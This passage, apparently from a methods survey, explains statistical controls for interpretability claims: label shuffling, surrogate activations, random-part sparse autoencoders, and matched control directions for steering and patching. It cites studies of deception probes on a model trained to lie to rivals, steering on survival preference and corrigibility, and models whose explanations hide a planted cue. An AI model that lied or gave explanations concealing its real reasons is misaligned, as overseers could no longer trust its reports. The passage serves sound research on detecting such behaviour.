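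In Zare's study, a probe could tell which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUC of 1.000 on all five pretrained models, while shuffled labels gave about 0.5. If all the patients in a study came from one dataset and all the healthy people from the other, a probe could therefore outperform every shuffled-label control without detecting any disease. Probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested face a similar problem, since test prompts may also differ from ordinary ones in style.

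*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game to demonstrate the problem for truth probes. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter. One version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained on this game by reinforcement learning, lied to rivals every time.

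On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained on these trials to read the true bit therefore has the same weights, accuracy, description length and p-value against shuffled labels as one trained to read the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of $a$ for the true bit has an AUC of $1 - a$ for the prescribed answer.

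At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 when scored against the truth on rival trials. It ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. The truth could still be decoded from the same activations, since a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000. A researcher who took the first probe for a truth probe might miss this and conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

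The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the rival trials. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. The perfect score shows that a linear probe can recover the truth, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one version of the system prompt and one carried over from another version both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Either would easily beat shuffled labels on those trials, but on the same rival trials their AUCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

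When tested on more varied lies, deception probes can also rank honest statements as more deceptive than the lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples of deception and tested them on four other datasets of lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The AUC of a standard linear probe ranged from 0.13 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and the layer. Probes trained and tested within a single dataset averaged 0.93, but they used activations from a follow-up question, so the results are not directly comparable. An AUC of 0.13 is as far from chance as 0.87, so that probe had probably learned a feature whose correlation with lying was reversed in the new dataset.

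Shuffling labels can rule out chance and, if the researcher repeats the whole analysis for each shuffle, overfitting, but it can't rule out a confounded label. She can test for a particular confound by restricting the shuffle. For example, to check whether a truth probe reads only the prescribed answer, she shuffles the truth labels among examples that have the same prescribed answer. On ally trials, those examples also have the same true bit, so every shuffle returns the original labels and p = 1. This is correct, because these data can't show whether the probe reads the truth or only the prescribed answer.

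Once she adds rival trials, each group contains both values of the bit and the test can detect a difference. She should use a linear probe, because a more flexible one could compute the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role. She also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which she may not have if nobody has caught it lying yet. The restricted shuffle controls only for confounds she has thought of.

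## Permuted activations and random dictionaries

Some claims about activations involve no labels, so shuffling labels can't test them. Examples include claims that a layer's activations form clusters, that related concepts lie at right angles to each other, or that two models arrange the same images in the same way. A researcher can test such claims by randomizing the activations while leaving the weights unchanged. Neuroscientists call the randomized activations surrogate data.

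### Three kinds of surrogate

Activations can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The simplest surrogate shuffles each column independently. Each neuron keeps its own set of values, but the neurons no longer vary together. If two neurons always had equal values, a single axis would account for all their variance before the shuffle and about half of it afterwards.

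To preserve the correlations as well, the researcher can draw new activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These have the same main axes of variation but no clusters.

A random rotation multiplies every activation by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$. This preserves all lengths, distances and angles, and therefore any clusters, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old neurons.

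| Surrogate | Preserved structure | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron permuted across inputs | Each neuron's distribution | Neurons vary together | A neuron is silent on most inputs |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | Means, variances and pairwise correlations | Activations form clusters | A few axes account for most of the variance |
| Random rotation | The whole shape of the cloud of activations | A single neuron tracks a property | A linear probe can read a property |

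The last column lists effects that the surrogate preserves, and the test has no power to detect those. Rotation and linear probes are the clearest case. A linear probe with weights $w$ scores an activation $x$ as $w \cdot x$. An orthogonal matrix satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, so

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qx) = w^\top Q^\top Q x = w \cdot x$$

For every probe on the real activations, some probe on the rotated ones gives identical scores. Ridge regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, makes no difference, because $Qw$ has the same length as $w$. A deception probe of this kind has the same accuracy after every rotation, so p = 1 however well the model represents deception. (If the researcher first rescales each neuron to the same variance, a ridge probe's accuracy may change a little, but that says nothing about deception.)

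Rotation is much more useful for claims about individual neurons. Suppose one of 768 neurons tracks whether code is insecure, and all 768 vary independently and by the same amount. After a random rotation, a typical coordinate has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, with the original neuron, and the best of the 768 reaches only about 0.12. The real neuron would therefore track insecurity far better than the rotated coordinates, even if the researcher searched again for the best one after every rotation.

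Gaussian surrogates can be too easy to beat. Many neurons are near zero on most inputs and large on a few, which a Gaussian distribution doesn't reproduce. This alone could make real activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct sparsely, even if the neurons were unrelated to each other. A researcher who finds that real activations are easier to reconstruct than Gaussian ones should therefore also try shuffling each neuron's activations independently across inputs, which preserves each neuron's distribution but breaks the relationships between neurons. Otherwise she may mistake an effect of the individual distributions for evidence that the neurons are related.

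Permuting each neuron's activations across all inputs also breaks their link with any labels. If the claim is that neurons encode a label jointly, a researcher should permute each neuron's activations separately, and only among inputs with the same label. For example, two neurons might have equal values on honest answers and opposite values on lies, while each neuron's own distribution is the same for both. Neither neuron alone can distinguish lies from honest answers, but comparing the two identifies every lie. The restricted permutation preserves each neuron's relation to the label but destroys the joint code.

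### Loops in motor cortex

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began to analyse recordings of many brain cells at once. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether the patterns found in such data go beyond what its simpler features already imply. One such pattern is rotational dynamics, in which the activity of motor cortex traces loops during a movement when plotted along suitable axes. But plotting two cells' activity against each other also gives a loop if both signals rise and fall smoothly, one slightly later than the other.

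Their surrogates match the means and correlations of the real recordings across neurons, time and experimental conditions, and are otherwise random. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, a study of people with paralysis, used them to test whether rotations during speech were surprising given how smooth and correlated the recordings were. A language model's activations have a similar layout, with token positions in place of time and prompts in place of conditions. This kind of test would also suit a claim that activations trace a loop or some other path as the model processes a text.

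This test has less power with fewer signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* applied it to neurons, using 1,000 surrogates. Rotations were significant in the full population, but not when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. A non-significant result for the muscles would therefore have been uninformative, so they compared the muscles with equally small random samples of neurons. A researcher who wants to compare a handful of SAE latents with a whole layer should likewise use equally small random samples from that layer.

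### Concepts at right angles

Work on the geometry of concepts in language models shows what can happen without such a comparison. In two 2024 papers, Kiho Park and colleagues studied the unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They first whitened these vectors, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. In Google's Gemma-2B, the vector for "animal" was then perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the vectors for kinds of animal formed the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a triangle.

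In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with two kinds of null. They replaced the animals with nonsense categories of unrelated objects in the trained model and, separately, kept the animals but replaced the unembedding vectors with random ones. Right angles and polytopes appeared with both nulls. They also tested emotion words and found that the representations of joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

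A short calculation shows why whitening makes this happen. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal to each other, with length 1. Choose any three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, call them a category, and represent it by their mean $m = (a + b + c)/3$. Then

$$m \cdot (a - m) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The category vector is orthogonal to the difference between a member's vector and the category vector, whatever the tokens mean. This holds only approximately in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and far more tokens. But the cosines between random directions in that many dimensions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022, so the angles look like right angles on a plot. Polytopes are just as easy to obtain, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the shape formed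 by a few others.

These comparisons rely on plots, with no p-values, but the pattern is clear enough to show that right angles aren't evidence that Gemma learned a hierarchy of animals. The comparisons don't show that it failed to learn one. Nonsense categories are already almost perfectly orthogonal, so real categories can't be noticeably more so, and the researcher needs a different test statistic.

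Other geometric claims are better supported against a chance baseline. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that SAE latents that tend to be active together also lie near each other, far more than random geometry would predict. It also found that the cloud of latent directions is stretched more along some axes than others. This second finding rejects a null of uniformly random directions, but a covariance-matched surrogate would be stretched in the same way, so the stretching is not evidence of structure beyond the covariance.

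### Similarity between models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network processes images and another text. The evidence comes from similarity scores. A common one is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Two models process the same $n$ inputs, which gives activation tables $X$ and $Y$ with a row for each input. After subtracting each column's mean,

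$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every dimension of one model and every dimension of the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this sum grows with the width of the models even when their representations are unrelated. Each chance covariance is small, but wider models have more of them. For independent Gaussian activations with $d$ uncorrelated dimensions in each model, CKA is about $d/(n + d)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, that is 0.5 for models with 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for models with 4,096. Real activations vary mainly along fewer axes, so their baseline is lower but still above zero.

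Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models can score higher just because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling which inputs are paired. They leave $X$ alone and permute the rows of $Y$, so that the activation for one image lines up with the activation for another image's caption. This preserves everything within each model and breaks only the correspondence between them. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same permutation to all layers of the second model and take the maximum again. They then rescale the observed score $s$ as

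$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. An observed CKA of 0.5 with $\tau = 0.4$ becomes 0.17. On artificial data with no relationship, the method kept the Type I error rate at or below 5%, and its power rose quickly as they added a shared signal.

They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' performance ranking, which looked like convergence. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, a weaker trend. It barely affected a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Chance overlap on this measure is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the models' width, and the correlation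 with performance stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses their permutation scheme.

Under this null hypothesis, the two models have no relationship, so rejecting it establishes little about whether they share a model of reality. The test would probably also reject it for two untrained language models given the same sentences, because each would give similar activations to sentences with many words in common. Gröger and colleagues also note that grouped inputs need a restricted permutation, as grouped labels do.

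### Recovering known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides two checks that SAEs need. One tests whether SAEs find real features when the true features are known, and the other tests whether their benchmark scores depend on what they learned.

For the first, the researchers created artificial 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 features from a dictionary of 3,200 random directions. They tested four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents, and gave each the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents.

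When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of 3,200 true features.

In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. This helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a particular rare feature,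 such as one for deception.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The second check uses a real, fully trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE, so the null tests the SAE as a tool. Heap and colleagues had instead randomized the network and trained the SAE normally.

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active on a given input and how strongly. Its decoder holds the latents' directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

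- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay random while the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points

They compared these restricted versions with fully trained SAEs on standard benchmarks. Interpretability measures how well a language model's descriptions of latents predict when those latents are active, much as in Heap and colleagues' experiment. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a profession. Causal editing swaps latents between inputs, for example to make the model output that Paris is in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The best restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69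 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

No single restricted SAE achieved all these scores. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions either uniformly or from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
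|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 on sparse probing comes from a frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on causal editing from the soft-frozen one.

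A frozen decoder is also a weak null for interpretability and sparse probing. Both benchmarks depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and this SAE's encoder is fully trained. A latent can learn to respond to sentiment even though its decoder direction is random. The frozen encoder is a better null for these benchmarks. It scored 0.638 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. These results are worse than the trained SAE's, but still high for random weights. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance.

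An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527, so a near-tie on that model means little. On Gemma's middle layer, the trained SAE scored 0.720, while the frozen decoders were only slightly above 0.5.

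*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides a way to judge the smaller gaps. Chanin evaluated one SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single scores. It was 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.012 for probing with five, and 0.016 for interpretability. By these rough standards, the 0.03 gap in single-latent probing could be noise, while the 0.03 gap in interpretability and the 0.05 gap in five-latent probing are probably real.

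The significance tests in *Sanity Checks* also favour the trained SAEs more often than the headline scores suggest. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining tests had little power. The benchmarks therefore detect some learning, but an SAE with random parts can achieve most of a good score on interpretability or sparse probing, so the score alone is poor evidence that an SAE found the model's own features.

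### Whether a soft-frozen decoder is a null

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on reconstruction and causal editing, so it matters whether it really lacks what the trained SAE has learned. The researchers defend it with a probability bound. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2304 \times 0.8^2}{2}\right) \approx 10^{-320}$$

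Even with 73,728 latents, there is essentially no chance that one of them starts close enough to reach the feature.

However, a latent can be useful without reaching the feature exactly. A decoder direction at the limit of its range has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose $u$. Almost every feature is nearly at right angles to $r$, so $u$ can point almost exactly at the feature, and $d$ then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore be about 30 times as well aligned with a feature as a random one.

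The soft-frozen and uniform frozen decoders start from the same kind of random directions, but only the soft-frozen decoder lets them move during training. Letting them move raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785 and the causal editing score from 0.562 to 0.728, but did not improve probing accuracy. The soft-frozen decoder does well at causal editing because of what it learned, so using it as a null for learned directions produces a Narcissus effect.

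The researchers also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681, which they take as evidence that the benchmarks are insensitive to learned directions. But under that limit, a direction can still have a cosine of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. The experiment does show that an SAE can score well without its directions moving far. The directions of ordinary SAEs may not move far early in training either. After 10% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points.

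### Removing matched features

A different test statistic separates trained SAEs from random ones much more sharply. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of an image model and matched their features one to one by direction. Li then removed a feature from the model's activations and, separately, removed the matching feature found by another SAE. A pair passed if the two removals changed the model's output similarly, with the difference between the changes at most half the size of the first change.

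Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed in three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. These two nulls are easy to beat, because there is little reason to expect random directions or mismatched features to produce the same change. For a more demanding third control, Li trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the covariance of the real activations. On one image model, these SAEs left 10.6% of the layer's variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on the real activations. Covariance alone was almost enough for good reconstruction, but pairs still rarely passed in the controls.

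Li's test measures what happens to the output, which no score based only on activations can determine. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose a model's activations never vary along some direction on ordinary prompts. Two models could then match on every ordinary prompt but respond differently when a researcher pushes their activations along that direction. Every correlation, probe score and comparison with surrogate data would be the same for both.

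The problem also arises in practice. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a standard activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four models, predictions based on linear probes got the direction of such changes right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on the output's gradients with respect to the activations.

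## Random and matched directions in steering and patching experiments

Steering and other interventions can show that a direction in activation space affects a model's behaviour, but any sufficiently large change to the activations also affects behaviour. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the chosen direction in particular, unless the researcher knows what other directions would have done.

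*CogBias* (2026) fitted directions for several cognitive biases and steered language models along them to reduce the biases, then repeated the steering with 100 random directions of the same length. The learned and random directions had statistically indistinguishable effects in all eight combinations of direction and model. Where the gap was largest, the learned direction changed the bias score by −0.116 and the random ones by −0.087 on average, three quarters as much. Each comparison used only 50 test prompts per type of bias, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the learned directions. Still, random steering plausibly reduces bias by itself, since anything that makes a model's answers more erratic will weaken a systematic tendency.

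### One random direction is one null case

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event comes next in a story a model is writing. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction for social events, which change the relationships between characters. At the second-highest strength, with 100 stories per condition, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points. A random direction of the same length also lowered the share, by 6.6 points at that strength and 7.8 at the highest, and the 95% confidence intervals for both of these decreases excluded zero.

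The 100 stories measure the effect of this random direction fairly well, but they don't show how much the effect varies between random directions. If most random directions lower the share by about 7 points, part of the 24.4-point drop is probably due to disruption. If random directions often shift the share by 20 points either way, the effect of the probe's direction is unremarkable.

Jung and colleagues found that the probe's direction differed from the random one with p < 0.001. That p-value comes from comparing stories, so it shows that these two directions have different effects, not that the probe's direction is unusual among directions. A test of whether it is unusual would have only one random direction to compare it with, so p couldn't be lower than 0.5. They themselves call a single random direction a limited control.

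### What a control direction can match

Many steering directions come from a method called contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects $n$ pairs of texts, such as the same question with a sycophantic answer and with an honest one. For each pair she subtracts one activation from the other, which gives a difference $d_i$. The steering direction is the average of these differences, usually rescaled to a standard length. A control direction can share various features with it:

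| Control direction | What it matches | What could still explain a larger effect of the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | The size of the push | The real direction disrupts the model more at the same length |
| Random, same covariance as the activations | The axes along which activations vary | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | The examples and the fitting procedure | Some other property that varies with the labels |
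| Random, same off-target KL divergence | The disruption on unrelated prompts | The fitting procedure, or another property that varies with the labels |

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared a steering vector with random vectors matched to it only in length. Steering Gemma-2-9B along a direction for explaining things by analogy raised a quality score from 3.22 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, while the random vectors left it at about 3.22, so length alone does not explain the gain. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions points mostly along axes where real activations barely vary, and the rest of the network may hardly respond to it.

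Matching the covariance makes the control fairer, but pushing an activation towards a random target also removes some of what the activation already contained, because the push equals the target minus the current activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) avoids this by drawing two random activations with matched covariance and pushing along the difference between them.

To scramble the labels, as in a permutation test for a probe, the researcher flips a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as sycophantic. This reverses the sign of $d_i$ half the time. She then averages the differences and rescales the result as before.

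Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disruption that a push causes. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, $p$, and with steering, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero if steering changes nothing. The off-target KL divergence is the average of this sum over prompts unrelated to the behaviour under test. Without looking at the effect on the behaviour, Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction, real or random, until its off-target KL was between 0.09 and 0.11.

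Equal lengths don't guarantee equal disruption. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the activations. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for the learned direction as for a random one, the learned direction causes four times the disruption at the same length. The random push has to be twice as long for a fair comparison. A researcher who matched only length might credit the learned direction with an effect that any equally disruptive push would have, which would be a Jack Horner effect.

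KL matching can also be too strict. A refusal direction may cause refusals even on unrelated prompts. The researcher would then count part of the intended effect as disruption and scale up the random directions to match it.

### Seven behaviours in four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran three of these controls on a large scale. The experiment tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, a preference for the model's own survival, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test question had two answers, one of which displayed the behaviour. Raj measured the gain as how far the probability of that answer moved in the intended direction.

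Raj chose layers and strengths on separate data, subject to limits on how much the model's scores on three general benchmarks could fall. This produced 109 steering settings. On new questions, the mean gain was 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). For each setting, Raj also drew 20 control directions of each kind.

| Control | Mean gain of the control directions | Settings where the real direction beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
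|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Same off-target KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

Raj concludes that the gains depend on the learned directions and not on the size or disruptiveness of the push. This is well supported as a claim about averages, but the near-zero means of the controls are weaker evidence than they look. Every random or scrambled direction is as likely to occur as its exact opposite, so if pushing one way raises a score about as much as pushing the other way lowers it, the mean will be close to zero however strong the individual directions are. Raj also steered both towards and away from each behaviour, so a disruption that always raised the score would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and would largely cancel out.

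The spread of the null gains is therefore more informative than their mean, and scrambled labels are by far the hardest control to beat here. In Llama 3.1, the real direction's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the scrambled-label gains in only 17 of 32 settings. These percentiles are rough because they come from 20 draws, and Raj treats them as descriptive.

Another check that takes little extra work is to reverse the direction and see whether the effect reverses too. Raj did this with free-form answers, which another language model scored from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with the direction subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the direction added. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether the direction was added or subtracted. General disruption would produce the hallucination result, since a disrupted model may invent more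 facts in both cases.

### When scrambled labels recover the direction

Scrambled labels are hard to beat partly because a scrambled direction can point almost the same way as the real one. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs, and all the differences $d_i$ are the same vector, with length 1, so their average also has length 1. If she scrambles the labels by flipping signs at random, most of the differences cancel, and the average typically has a length of about 0.1. It still lies along the same line, so rescaling it to length 1 gives either the real direction or its exact opposite. Nearly half of her null directions are then identical to the real one, and p is close to 0.5 even though the pairs are perfectly consistent.

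The evidence of consistency was in the length of the average, and rescaling discards it. This is another Narcissus effect. More pairs don't help, because the scrambled average gets shorter and she rescales it by more. Luo and colleagues show that the typical cosine between scrambled and real directions is roughly

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where $u$ is the real direction with length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the example, $A$ is 1. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the cosines had standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92.

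The main experiment steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared the real direction with 320 control directions of each kind at matched off-target KL. The real direction shifted the log-odds of the preferred answer by 4.23 on average.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of the shift | Draws that matched or beat the real direction | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
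|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Random, within the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 |

The direction beat both kinds of random direction but not the scrambled labels at the 0.01 threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, the next by two and the largest by one. An earlier run with 100 draws could not have passed, because the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, which is about 0.03 after correction.

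The four scrambled directions that outperformed the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. This shows that directions close to the real one work about as well, which is no reason to doubt that the direction matters. Luo and colleagues accept the failed test but interpret it narrowly. They point out that a permutation test can have a valid Type I error rate and still be unable to distinguish the real direction from its near neighbours. They recommend publishing the cosine similarities along with the p-value.

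Two other results limit what the successful comparisons show. The random directions, matched to the real one on off-target KL, shifted the log-odds by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real effect. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real direction produced 73% of its effect. Beating random directions is therefore evidence that the real direction is in a useful region of activation space, but that exact direction may not be special.

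Comparisons with control directions cannot show whether the researcher has named the effect correctly. Luo and colleagues tested whether their directions make a model correct false beliefs. They used 64 facts and two versions of each prompt, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right, with two models and two scoring methods. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but when the user was right, it lowered the score in three of them. These results suggest that steering makes the model contradict users more often. If the researchers had tested only mistaken users, steering would have appeared to reduce sycophancy.

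### A cue that may or may not reach the explanation

A language model's explanation of its answer may draw on whatever caused the answer, or the model may construct a reason that fits. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) investigated this by planting a known cause. It added a sentence before each multiple-choice question reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but only 0.4% to 6.4% of the explanations, depending on the model, attributed the answer to the expert.

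An explanation can leave out the expert even if the cue influenced the computation behind it, so the text can't settle the question. Eftekharizadeh considered three kinds of internal evidence and paired each with a rival explanation and a control that tests it:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for producing any text | Other components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
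| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with a neutral sentence of the same length |
| A direction fitted to the activations predicts the cue | The model encodes the cue there without using it to explain | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, and a random one with matched covariance |

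In the main experiments, all three kinds of evidence looked favourable at some stage, but none passed its control. The clearest case is the fitted direction in Llama-3.2-3B, which predicted differences between cues with an $R^2$ of 0.95 on questions not used to fit it. Eftekharizadeh erased the activation's component along this direction at the point where the model answers, then measured how the probabilities for the first word of the explanation changed. This change is scaled so that 1 equals the effect of actually replacing the cue with one that names a different wrong option.

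Erasing the direction scored 0.0028 (95% confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which is under a third of one percent of the natural effect but clearly above zero. It also beat the covariance-matched random direction with each of three random seeds, so a researcher who used only that control would have reported a specific effect. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the erasure effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the upper confidence bound on this share must be below 50%, so the result failed that test.

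How much we can learn about the model from this failure depends on what the scrambled directions contain. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels by assigning each question's difference in activations to a random pair of options, so each scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of differences between cues. Erasing it may remove some real information about the cue, since Luo and colleagues' scrambled directions also kept much of the real direction. Alternatively, the fitting procedure may tend to find influential directions whatever the cue is. The cosines between the real and scrambled directions would help distinguish these two possibilities. Either way, beating a geometry-matched random direction was not enough to show that the explanation depends on which option the expert named.

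Eftekharizadeh interprets such failures only as "not established", since the model might represent the cue in another subspace, at another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, to avoid searching for one where the intervention happened to work. But that criterion favours early layers, where the activations are still close to the prompt's words, and the explanation may draw on the cue elsewhere.

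### Activations from a different run

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model, the donor, into another run. Patching needs a null for the same reason steering does, but the natural control is to patch from a different donor.

In a test on 40 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the answering run into the explaining run. This moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 when the answering run had the original cue and by 0.189 when it had a different one, so nearly all of the effect did not depend on which cue was used. Much of the effect arose because deleting the cue sentence from a prompt shifts every later word to a new position, and the patch had therefore replaced the activations of unrelated words with activations from the cue.

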